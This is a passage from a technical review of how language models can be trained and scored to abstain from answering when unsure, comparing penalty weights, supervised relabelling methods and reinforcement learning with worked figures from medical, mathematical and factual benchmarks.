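Weighting errors in this way can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the questions that had answers, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%. But on a penalty-weighted scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.82 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more often, which helped its score in subjects with low penalties for errors and hurt it in subjects with high penalties. The weighting does not explain the whole gap, because half of the test consists of questions that a model should decline, and Gemini declined 92%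 of those, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the grader sets one penalty per question, it still penalizes a dose that is slightly too low as much as one that is ten times too high. To penalize them differently, the grader must set a separate penalty for each wrong answer. The model then has to learn how likely each kind of mistake is, as well as how likely its answer is to be right.

### Filling in the missing costs

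Demir had no estimate of k and used 1, 5 and 10 as illustrative values. Researchers have found several substitutes for measured costs, but each still requires some judgement.

People find it easier to compare two harms than to put a number on one. Lei and colleagues therefore had language models look at four questions at a time and pick the ones where failure would have the most and least serious consequences. A statistical model turned these choices into a continuous scale, and human annotators checked a selection. The comparisons show which errors are worse, but not how many times worse an error is than a needless lookup, so the researchers still had to choose how to turn positions on the scale into penalties.

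Experts can also rate specific mistakes. For *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated the potential harm of wrong next steps in patients' care on a five-level World Health Organization scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Unlike Lei and colleagues' costs, such ratings distinguish between wrong answers to the same question. A developer must still decide whether a severe harm counts 5 or 50 times as much as a moderate one.

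The penalty for declining may be easier to set, because someone has to deal with the unanswered questions. Lei and colleagues derive their penalty for needless refusals from a limit on the number of follow-up requests. For example, if a hospital's pharmacists can take 50 extra calls a day, the hospital can raise the penalty for declining until the model sends them no more than 50. The hospital then doesn't have to estimate what each call costs.

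Past decisions can also indicate how much worse one error is than another. The triage study asked models for the probability of an emergency and for a decision on each patient, then worked out which relative weighting of missed emergencies and needless trips best explained the decisions. A hospital could do the same with its own staff. If nurses routinely send in patients whose chance of an emergency is about 5%, they are acting as though a missed emergency were roughly 19 times as bad as a needless trip. That weighting may reflect fear of blame or a shortage of beds as well as the patients' interests.

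When developers have only judgement to go on, they can check how much that judgement affects the results. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI systems that assess cancer therapies, combines several kinds of error into a safety score. Approving an unsupported therapy has the largest weight, 0.30. Moving each weight up or down by 0.05 did not change the ranking of the systems. This is reassuring about small disagreements, but people may differ by a factor of ten on how bad a wrong dose is.

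For a penalty, the check should cover every value that informed people would defend. If they agree only that λ is between 5 and 20, the threshold is between 83.3% and 95.2%, and the disagreement affects only questions on which the model's confidence falls in that range. A developer can count these in a sample of real questions. Further argument about λ is worth the time if they make up 30% of the sample, but hardly if they make up 2%. Subramani and colleagues average a confidence estimator's performance over every possible threshold. This is useful for comparing estimators, but a hospital still has to choose one threshold for its model.

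### Who sets the value

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They suggest stating a threshold in the instructions for each test question, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Their argument is good for public benchmarks, which have no particular users, but weaker for a hospital that wants a model to answer nurses' questions about doses, because the hospital knows the application and the users.

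Researchers who publish training methods are also poorly placed to choose the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues give λ = 100 for medical diagnosis and λ = 1 for homework help as examples, but they don't derive either number from costs. A company that sells one model to many buyers has a similar problem, because a penalty that suits a firm with three rounds of checking will be too low for a lawyer who works alone.

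Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose the penalty, not the vendor. This is persuasive where the firm would both face the sanction for a false citation and lose the time spent on a needless review. People who represent themselves face the same consequences, but they may not know how often the tool is wrong or what a court does about false citations. If the choice were left to them, most would use whatever setting the vendor supplies.

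A hospital pays for a pharmacist's time when the model abstains, while the patient suffers if the model gives a wrong dose. A manager who looks only at the budget will therefore prefer a lower penalty than the patient would. Clinicians who answer for patients' safety should probably set the minimum penalty, using the developer's measurements of how many errors and unanswered questions each value produces.

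### Tuning the value on held-out questions

The threshold rule works only if p is the model's real chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows this chance. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on answers that are right 85% of the time. With λ = 10 the threshold is 90.9%, so the model answers and scores an average of 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65 per question, which is worse than the 0 it would get by declining.

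The confidence estimates must also separate right answers from wrong ones. Subramani and colleagues describe a model that is right on half of its answers and an estimator that gives every answer a 50% chance of being right. The estimator is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Another estimator gives 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 50% accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, while a threshold of 90% rejects them all.

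The practical response is to choose the setting by its results on held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used in training. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, did this for 14 chat models whose probabilities were mostly too high. For penalties of 1 and 2, they used whichever threshold scored best on 20 labelled questions instead of the one given by the formula. With a penalty of 2, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on other questions from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred.

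A model trained to abstain has no visible cut-off to adjust, so the developer has to vary the training penalty. The same penalty can have very different effects on different models. When Jha and colleagues trained two small models on medical exam questions with r_abs = 0, equivalent to λ = 1, IBM's Granite declined 78% of the test questions and Alibaba's Qwen declined 16%. Granite knew less medicine, so some difference was to be expected. Qwen also scored lower after training than before, even under the reward it was trained on. It went from 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong, or 35 points per hundred questions, to 55.7% right and 27% wrong, or about 29 points. The test had only about 100 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

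It therefore helps to distinguish the penalty used in training from the penalty that reflects the harm of a wrong answer in use. The developer can train several models with different penalties, score them all on held-out questions with the penalty that reflects the harm, and keep the best. Mohamadi and colleagues, who say that choosing λ is an empirical matter, compared models this way on competition mathematics. When each error lost 5 points, the model trained with λ = 2 scored 0.571 per question and the one trained with λ = 5 scored 0.561, practically a tie. When each error lost 10 points, the model trained with λ = 10 was clearly best, with 0.392 against 0.282 for the runner-up.

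A developer using a high penalty needs many more held-out questions than the 20 that Plaut and colleagues used. A model that is right on 95% of its answers will make about five errors in 100 answers, but it could easily make three or seven by chance. With λ = 20, making seven errors instead of three lowers the average score by 0.84 points per question, enough to reverse the choice between two models. The developer should then measure the chosen model on a further set of questions, because luck has usually raised the winner's score a little.

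Held-out questions also show when a penalty is too high for a model. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on medical exam questions with several penalties. With λ = 5, it answered about 7% of the test questions and got 87% of those right. With λ = 10, it declined 99.6% of the test questions. The confidence threshold at λ = 10 is 90.9%, which is higher than the accuracy any of their other medical models reached on the questions it answered, so a developer who needs that much confidence has to start with a model that has more medical knowledge.

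## Supervised losses that teach a model to decline

A developer can also build caution into supervised training, through either the loss function or the replies the model learns to imitate. The clearest example of a loss with a caution parameter comes from image classification.

### The gambler's loss

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treated classification as a bet on a horse race. A gambler divides a stake between the horses and some money held back. Each unit bet on the winner pays o, the other bets pay nothing, and the money held back keeps its value. A classifier with m classes can do the same with probability if it has one extra output, the reserve. All m + 1 outputs add up to 1, and training minimises the average of

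−log(o·b + r)

where b is the probability given to the correct class and r is the reserve. If r is zero, this is the ordinary training loss plus a constant.

The reserve counts no matter which class is correct, but only at a rate of 1. Lowering o reduces the rate for a correct bet but not for the reserve, so the model should put more probability in reserve.

Suppose a photograph of a rash has a 70% chance of showing one condition and a 10% chance of showing each of three others, and that o = 3. If the classifier bets in these proportions, its stake becomes 2.1 when the leading condition is correct and 0.3 otherwise. If it bets 0.55 on the leading condition and reserves 0.45, its stake still becomes 2.1 when that condition is correct, but 0.45 otherwise. Calculus shows that this split is the best one. When the other conditions are equally likely, the best reserve is o(1 − p)/(o − 1), up to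 a maximum of 1, where p is the probability of the leading condition.

The classifier declines when the reserve exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the example works out as follows.

| Payoff o | Best reserve when p = 70% | Decision | Confidence needed to answer | Equivalent penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | Answer | 66.7% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | Decline | 75.0% | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | Decline | 83.3% | 5 |
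| 1.4 | 1.00 | Decline | 85.7% | 6 |

The payoff must be between 1 and m, the number of classes. If it is below 1, even a bet that is certain to win loses money, so the best policy is to reserve everything. If it is above m, spreading the stake evenly over all the classes always returns more than reserving it.

A low payoff can also ruin training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network learned to decline every image when the payoff o was below 6.3. An untrained network has about a one-in-ten chance of naming the right class, so declining everything is probably the quickest way to reduce the loss, and the network then never learns the classes. Liu, Wang and colleagues solved this by using the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data and then switching to the gambler's loss. Their best CIFAR-10 model used o = 2.2.

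When that model answered 80% of the images, 0.66% of its answers were wrong. At the same coverage, an ordinary classifier that declined whenever its highest probability was low was wrong on 1.05%. At 70% coverage the two were practically equal, at 0.43% and 0.42%. The gambler's model also made fewer errors when it answered everything, so part of its lead came from better classification rather than better abstention.

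*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), a later comparison, is less favourable to the gambler's loss. In one set of results, the gambler's loss had an error rate of 26.1% at 80% coverage, compared with 15.3% for the plain probability threshold. Reducing coverage from 99% to 70% cut the threshold method's error rate by over a third, but the gambler's by only about a sixth.

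Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that anyone can calculate the best reserve from an ordinary classifier's probabilities, but argue that the special loss is still worthwhile because it gives the network a better internal representation of the images. The loss also gives the developer two controls: o, which is fixed during training, and the cut-off, which can be changed afterwards.

### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

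An image classifier chooses from a fixed list, so it needs only one extra output for declining. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so developers usually keep the ordinary loss and change the target replies. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) had the model attempt each training question once, then trained it to express uncertainty on those it got wrong. Later researchers have copied the method, either replacing the answer with "I don't know" or adding a marker of uncertainty after it.

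This rule has no number to adjust, and a single attempt is a crude test of whether the model knows the answer. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, its target still has a 30% chance of becoming "I don't know".

Relabelling can also make a model give far fewer correct answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that it lowered the share of correct answers on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. They attribute this over-abstention to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

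One conflict arises between similar questions. Suppose a model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked where O'Hare airport is, but gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford airport, which is in Rockford. Relabelling keeps "Chicago" as the target for the O'Hare question and makes "I don't know" the target for the Rockford question. The model represents the two questions in almost the same way, so training on one affects its reply to the other. It may tend to decline both because "I don't know" is the same reply every time, while the correct answers all differ. The training sets in this study also contained four "I don't know" examples for every answered one.

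The other conflict arises because the labels become outdated as the model trains. When Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on questions it already knew well, its chance of being right rose on 69% of the questions where that chance had been below half. The relabelled targets would still have trained it to decline those questions. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) had already noted that the labels for what a model gets right would change during training.

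Their remedy, CRaFT, selects the training examples more carefully:

1. Measure how often the model is right on each question and how certain it is of its answers.
2. Train it briefly on the questions it knows best, then measure again.
3. Discard any poorly answered question on which it has improved.
4. Use "I don't know" as the target for the least certain of the remaining poorly answered questions, and keep the original answers for the most certain of the well-answered ones.

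The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on Natural Questions, a set of open questions. The models tested on MMLU were trained on questions from the same exam, while those tested on Natural Questions were trained on TriviaQA. Selective risk is calculated from the other figures.

| | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | MMLU: selective risk | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong | Natural Questions: selective risk |
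|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 33% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 60% |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure | 50.0% | 17.0% | 25% | 31.1% | 38.6% | 55% |
| Simple relabelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 25% | 17.2% | 25.6% | 60% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 15% | 19.0% | 27.5% | 59% |

On MMLU, CRaFT gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as simple relabelling, but also about 11 fewer right answers per hundred questions. CRaFT was meant to reduce over-abstention, but it improved on simple relabelling here by declining more often and choosing better which questions to decline. That trade-off suits a hospital with λ = 5, where CRaFT scores about 5 points per hundred questions and simple relabelling scores −44. MMLU includes medical and legal subjects, but the published results combine them with the other subjects.

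On Natural Questions, both trained models declined more than half of the questions, but their selective risk hardly changed, which suggests they were declining almost at random. Instructing the original model to say "I don't know" when unsure gave more right answers and a lower selective risk. Developers should therefore test abstention on questions from a different source than the training set.

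Zhu and colleagues rank models by a Truthful Helpfulness Score, which equals the share of right answers minus λ times the share of wrong ones. The penalty λ is the ratio of right to wrong answers before training, about 2.0 for Llama 3 on MMLU and 0.7 on Natural Questions. A model that is more accurate before training therefore gets a higher penalty for each error, regardless of how much harm the error does. Developers should recalculate the results with their own penalty.

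### Weighting examples by what the model knows

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tests each training question five times instead of once. Each attempt follows a different set of three worked examples, and a second language model compares the answer with the key. The share of right attempts is the knowledge score, s. Training then multiplies the question's usual loss by

w = (5s + 1)/6

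A question that the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one that it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. The weights differ because training a model on facts it doesn't know seems to encourage it to invent answers. If s is zero, the target is the correct answer followed by an "I don't know" marker.

The marker comes last so that the model can write its answer before deciding whether to flag it. Users can also turn the marker off and see only answers, but they can't adjust the level of caution.

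The paper compares this method with R-Tuning on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, using the small model Llama 3.2 3B. The figures below, calculated from the paper's reported rates, show the outcomes per hundred questions.

| | R-Tuning | Knowledge weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no marker | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong, no marker | 8 | 40 |
| Right, but marked "I don't know" | 15 | 4 |
| Wrong, and marked "I don't know" | 72 | 41 |

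R-Tuning put the marker on three quarters of the model's right answers, while knowledge weighting put it on about a fifth. Knowledge weighting scored 4.3 on the paper's main metric, and R-Tuning scored −2.0. The metric gives partial credit for marking a wrong answer and deducts points for marking a right one, but deducts nothing for leaving a wrong answer unmarked.

For a medical developer, those unmarked errors are the main danger. If a marked answer counts as an abstention and λ = 1, R-Tuning scores about −4 points per hundred questions and knowledge weighting scores −26. Knowledge weighting scores higher only when λ is below about 0.3. A model that declined every question would score 0, so neither model is good enough for medical use.

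The rule for adding the marker explains much of this. A question the model got right once in five attempts received no marker, but answering with a 20% chance of being right makes sense only if λ is 0.25 or less. A developer with a higher penalty could mark every question scoring below a stricter cut-off.

Teaching the model to use the marker also lowered its accuracy. The model got 18.5% of the MedQA questions right when it learned the marker, compared with 21.1% with the same weights but no marker and 20.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

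### Cutting the target to the model's ability

The methods above use the answer key to write the replies for a model to imitate. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the replies from what the model got right. It generates several responses to each training question and splits them into fragments, such as single facts or steps of reasoning. A larger model with access to the correct answer then looks for errors. HALT removes the wrong facts from a biography. In a solution where each step depends on the previous one, it cuts everything from the first error onwards and adds "Unsure from here".

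HALT ranks the responses from the lowest share of correct fragments to the highest, and the adjustable number, α, sets how far up the ranking it goes to pick the target. A low α selects a less accurate response, so less text remains after HALT removes the errors, and the model learns to say less. For a question about Saint Daniel the Stylite, the target at α = 0.4 gave only the date of his death, while the target at α = 0.8 gave four facts.

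Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a Llama 3 70B model on biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine, using α = 0.4. On average, 87% of the fragments it wrote were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it supplied only about 25% of the correct fragments needed for full answers, roughly half as many as the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

HALT scored higher than a method that either answers in full or declines entirely. Its F1, which combines the correctness of a response with its completeness, was 0.68 in mathematics and 0.41 in coding, compared with 0.53 and 0.19 for the all-or-nothing method. An error late in a long solution doesn't make the earlier steps useless, so it makes sense that HALT's partial answers did better.

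The medical results are much closer. On MedExQA, a set of medical questions with written explanations, HALT had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.82 for cutting a random number of fragments from the end of each response. The original model already got about 84% of its medical fragments right, which left less for HALT to remove. F1 weights correctness and completeness equally, so it would understate HALT's value to a hospital that cares more about correctness than completeness.

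Changing α requires training another model. Training can also fail at very low values, where using the two weakest of five responses sometimes produced models that wrote almost nothing correct. The gambler's loss collapses similarly at low payoffs, although HALT changes the training examples, not the loss.

### A loss that changes confidence

A developer may want a model that still answers everything but has more trustworthy probabilities, so that other software can decide which answers to withhold. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, designed a loss for this purpose. It depends on two quantities at each position in the text: P, the probability of the token the model ranks highest, and H, the entropy, which is large when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The loss at a position is

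- −P · log(tanh H) if the highest-ranked token is wrong
- −(1 − P) · log(1 − tanh H) if it is right

The function tanh converts the entropy H to a number between 0 and 1. When the model is confident (P = 0.9, H = 0.3), the loss is about 1.11 if the token is wrong and 0.03 if it is right. When the model is unsure (P = 0.4, H = 1.5), the loss is about 0.04 if the token is wrong and 1.41 if it is right. Training averages the losses at wrong and right positions separately, then adds the two averages.

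Neither part of the loss rewards "I don't know", and no parameter represents the harm of an error. The loss therefore changes the model's confidence but doesn't set a rule for when to decline, so someone still has to choose a threshold after training.

The new loss improved calibration on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The average gap between Llama 2 7B's confidence and its accuracy was 3.4 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.9 with the new loss, and accuracy was almost the same. On TriviaQA the gap was 24 points with the ordinary loss and 21 with the new one, so a threshold based on the stated probabilities would remain unreliable.

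Krishnan and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on CoQA was less certain about biomedical questions. They measured uncertainty using the meanings of several sampled answers. A random biomedical question had higher uncertainty than a random CoQA question about 79% of the time after ordinary training and 91% with the new loss. A hospital could use such a signal to detect unfamiliar questions, but the test did not measure whether uncertainty separated right biomedical answers from wrong ones.

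### Keeping abstention after an update

A model that declines appropriately may stop doing so after it is trained on new facts, such as a hospital's new drug list. *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained two models on new facts and then asked them questions they could not be expected to answer, which both had previously declined. After ordinary fine-tuning of all their parameters, human judges found no appropriate admissions of ignorance. When the update used R-Tuning, the models appropriately admitted ignorance only 0% to 19% of the time, depending on the model and the new facts.

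SEAT freezes most of the model's parameters during the update. It also replaces the real names in copies of the training questions with invented ones, and penalises the model if its predictions on these copies drift from the original model's. Learning about one patient's record, for example, should not make the model more likely to invent details about another patient. Models trained with SEAT declined 95% to 100% of the unanswerable questions and still learned the new facts. They also recalled 99% of a set of known facts, so they were not declining everything.

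Medicine and law partly motivated SEAT, but its experiments used fictional facts and recent news. Its settings control how closely the updated model stays to the original, so they preserve the model's existing level of caution rather than set a new one.

### Building a penalty into the labels

The gambler's loss is the only method here with a conservativeness parameter in the loss itself. HALT's α has a similar effect through the choice of examples but doesn't correspond to any particular confidence threshold. R-Tuning and knowledge weighting use fixed rules to decide which examples express uncertainty, and the calibration loss leaves the decision to abstain to a later step.

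A developer can make relabelling adjustable by testing the model on each question several times and setting a minimum share of correct answers. CRaFT uses such a cut-off. To approximate a penalty of λ, the cut-off should equal the confidence threshold for that penalty. With λ = 5 the threshold is 83.3%, so a question tested ten times would keep its answer only if the model got it right at least nine times.

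But ten attempts give only a rough estimate. A question the model gets right 90% of the time would fail this test about 26% of the time, and one it gets right 70% of the time would pass about 15% of the time. With λ = 20 the cut-off is 95.2%, so all ten attempts would have to be right, and the 90% question, which should fail, would pass about 35% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors but take more computing. The trained model must also apply what it learned to new questions, which the models tested on Natural Questions largely failed to do.

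None of these studies reports separate results for legal questions. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2025) covers the task closest to legal research, training models to answer from a supplied text and to admit when they lack the knowledge to answer. Its two-stage training improved Llama 2 7B's handling of questions beyond its knowledge by up to 34.7%. A law firm would still have to test whether this training works on statutes and judgments, where a retrieved passage may look relevant but not settle the question.

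Relabelled examples can also prepare a model for reward training, which scores the model's current replies and so avoids stale labels.

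## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning lets a developer put the wrong-answer penalty directly into the reward, without rewriting any target replies. The simplest version is Reinforced Hesitation, which Mohamadi and colleagues used to train their fixed-penalty models.

### One training step

Reinforced Hesitation tells the model that it may abstain and changes the reward. The rest is ordinary reward training. On multiple-choice medical questions, one step works like this:

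1. A program takes 256 questions, adds "I don't know" to each as option E, and states the points for each outcome, including the penalty.
2. The model writes eight responses to every question. Each response contains some reasoning and ends with a letter in a box. The sampling is random, so the eight letters often differ.
3. The program compares the letters with the answer key. A right answer earns 1 point, E earns 0, and any other letter loses λ.
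4. A response with no readable letter loses 1.5λ, which is the penalty for a wrong answer plus a format penalty of 0.5λ.
5. The program updates the model, comparing each response with the average for its question.

The format penalty grows with λ because a fixed penalty would give the model little incentive to write readable answers when λ is large. With a fixed deduction of half a point and λ = 20, a wrong answer would lose 20 points and an unreadable one 20.5.

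Small models also tend to keep reasoning until they hit the length limit, which makes the response unreadable. So Mohamadi and colleagues gave their medical model 30 warm-up steps that penalized unreadable responses but not wrong answers. Its accuracy rose from 32.9% to 48.0%, almost entirely because it learned to finish in time. Without the warm-up, many early attempts would have received a penalty of 1.5λ, and a quick "I don't know" would probably have been the easiest way to avoid it.

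### How a group of answers sets the threshold

Most of the studies in this area use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same question. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, combined it with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the three-way reward with λ = 1. The strength of the push for or against a response is its advantage:

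(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Suppose the model writes two responses, "I don't know" and a wrong answer. If both score −1, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If "I don't know" scores 0 and the wrong answer scores −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for "I don't know" and −1 for the wrong answer.

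When the group also contains right answers, the result depends on the penalty. With four right answers, two wrong ones and two "I don't know"s, training discourages declining when λ = 1, but when λ = 5 the average falls to −0.75 and training encourages it. In general, if a group has R right and W wrong answers, declining scores above the average when R − λW is negative, which is the same as

R/(R + W) < λ/(1 + λ)

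The left side is the model's success rate when it attempts the question, and the right side is the confidence threshold. Each training step therefore applies the threshold rule to each question, using at most eight attempts to roughly estimate the model's chance of being right.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the penalty when a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know"s. With six wrong answers and two "I don't know"s, for example, the advantage is −0.58 for each wrong answer and +1.73 for each "I don't know", whatever the value of λ. On questions the model never gets right, a small penalty therefore pushes it towards declining as strongly as a large one. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant called Dr.GRPO, which leaves out the division, so a higher penalty gives a stronger push.

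Wei and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. They also tried different rewards for abstaining. The table shows results per hundred CRAG questions. All the scores for λ = 3 were calculated from their results, as were the shares of right answers for the models with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 3 |
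|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, which is true under their score, where each error deducts one point. If each error deducted three points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest, as the conversion to λ predicts.

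The abstentions were largely appropriate. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with a reward of 0 declined to answer 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong. Models trained only for accuracy got nearly all the questions in this set wrong.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for "I don't know" on questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed. Relabelling in supervised training has the same weakness.

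### The medical experiment

For their medical experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 25,600 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions. They trained a separate model at each of five penalties for 150 steps, or one and a half passes through the questions. The five runs took 138 GPU-hours in total, so trying several penalties on a model this small takes little compute.

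The models were tested on 4,183 other MedMCQA questions and on 1,273 questions from MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam. A typical MedMCQA test question asks for a fact in 11 words, while a typical MedQA question describes a patient in 114. Exact and near-duplicate matching found no question that appeared in both sets.

| Training penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Coverage: MedMCQA | Coverage: MedQA | Wrong, out of all questions: MedMCQA | Wrong, out of all questions: MedQA | Conditional accuracy: MedMCQA | Conditional accuracy: MedQA |
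|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 99.98% | 100.0% | 49.91% | 47.50% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 53.76% | 75.60% | 21.87% | 32.78% | 59.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.06% | 26.02% | 5.17% | 7.08% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.25% | 5.61% | 0.94% | 0.80% | 87.0% | 85.7% |

The model trained with λ = 10 declined more than 99% of both tests.

As intended, each increase in λ lowered coverage and raised conditional accuracy, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. But out of 1,000 MedMCQA questions, the model trained with λ = 5 would leave about 927 unanswered and get 63 right and 9 wrong, so a nurse using it would still have to call the pharmacist nearly every time.

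When every model is scored under every penalty, the models that abstain more often gain little. The scores are points per hundred MedMCQA questions, calculated from the results above.

| Training penalty | Each error loses 1 | Each error loses 2 | Each error loses 5 | Each error loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −49.8 | −199.5 | −449.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | −11.9 | −77.5 | −186.8 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 5.6 | −10.0 | −35.8 |
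| 5 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | −3.1 |

Declining every question scores 0 under any penalty. When a wrong answer loses 5 points, only the model trained with λ = 5 scores above 0, gaining 1.6 points per hundred questions. When a wrong answer loses 10 points, none of the four models scores above 0. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the large losses of a model that always answers but is often wrong, and a hospital could avoid the same losses by not using the model.

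In the table, raising λ from 1 to 2 lost about one right answer for each error avoided. Raising it from 2 to 5 lost about 2.3 right answers for each error avoided.

The model trained with λ = 1 answered 76% of the longer MedQA questions, compared with 54% of MedMCQA, although it was slightly less accurate on the MedQA questions it answered. A developer who set the penalty using short factual questions could therefore get a model that answers more often than expected on descriptions of real patients. Both tests also provide four options, one of which is correct, whereas a nurse's question has no such list.

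### More knowledge, fewer abstentions

Mohamadi and colleagues ran the same experiment on competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and larger model. They trained it on 3,994 problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark and tested it on 2,538 others.

| Training penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
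| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

With λ = 5, this model answered 87% of the problems, while the medical model answered 7%. The main reason is probably that it was more accurate to begin with. Before any penalty, it was right 88.5% of the time, already above the 83.3% threshold, while the medical model was right only half the time. The subject may matter too, because a model can check a calculation as it goes but can't use reasoning to check a drug interaction it never learned.

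The errors were also harder to remove than the table suggests, because the program marked mathematically correct answers wrong when their notation differed from the key's. Such answers made up about a fifth of the recorded errors for the models trained with λ between 1 and 5. Making a model more cautious does not help it avoid these penalties, since its answers are already right. The problem could be worse with a strict answer key in medicine and law, where the same answer can be worded in many ways.

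For comparison within medicine, Jha and colleagues also used MedMCQA to train two small models, Qwen (four billion parameters) and Granite (two billion). The table gives the results for all four abstention rewards.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Confidence threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25.0% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
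| −0.25 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65.0% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

A reward of −0.5 puts the threshold at 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, and as expected neither model declined anything.

At the most cautious setting, Qwen answered 58% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Mohamadi and colleagues' smaller model, at almost the same penalty, answered 21% and got 75.5% of those right. Before training, the larger model got 67.5% of the questions right. The pattern from mathematics therefore holds in medicine too, and current models should benefit from it because they know far more medicine than either of these. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested eleven bigger models on MedQA, most of them from 2024 and 2025, which got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong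 without penalty training.

With only about 100 test questions, these figures have a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The fall in Qwen's right answers to 60.6%, at the setting where it never declined, could be chance, but the fall to 48.0% at the most cautious setting is too large for that. At the most cautious setting, the model gave about 20 fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, which is a net gain at a penalty of 1.86 but a net loss if the penalty is below 0.9.

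### Which questions the models decline

A model with high conditional accuracy is usually right when it answers, but it may also decline questions it would have answered correctly. To test for this, Mohamadi and colleagues gave each model's declined questions to the model trained with λ = 0, which almost never abstains. If a model declined questions at random, the λ = 0 model would be as accurate on them as on the whole test.

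| Training penalty λ | MedMCQA (50.1% right overall) | MedQA (52.5% right overall) | MATH (88.5% right overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 36.0% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 47.6% | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | – | – | 75.2% |

Each figure is the share of a model's declined questions that the always-answering model answered correctly. All the figures are below its overall rate, so the models did not abstain at random. The abstentions were well targeted in mathematics, where the model trained with λ = 1 declined only 154 problems and the always-answering model got about two thirds of them wrong.

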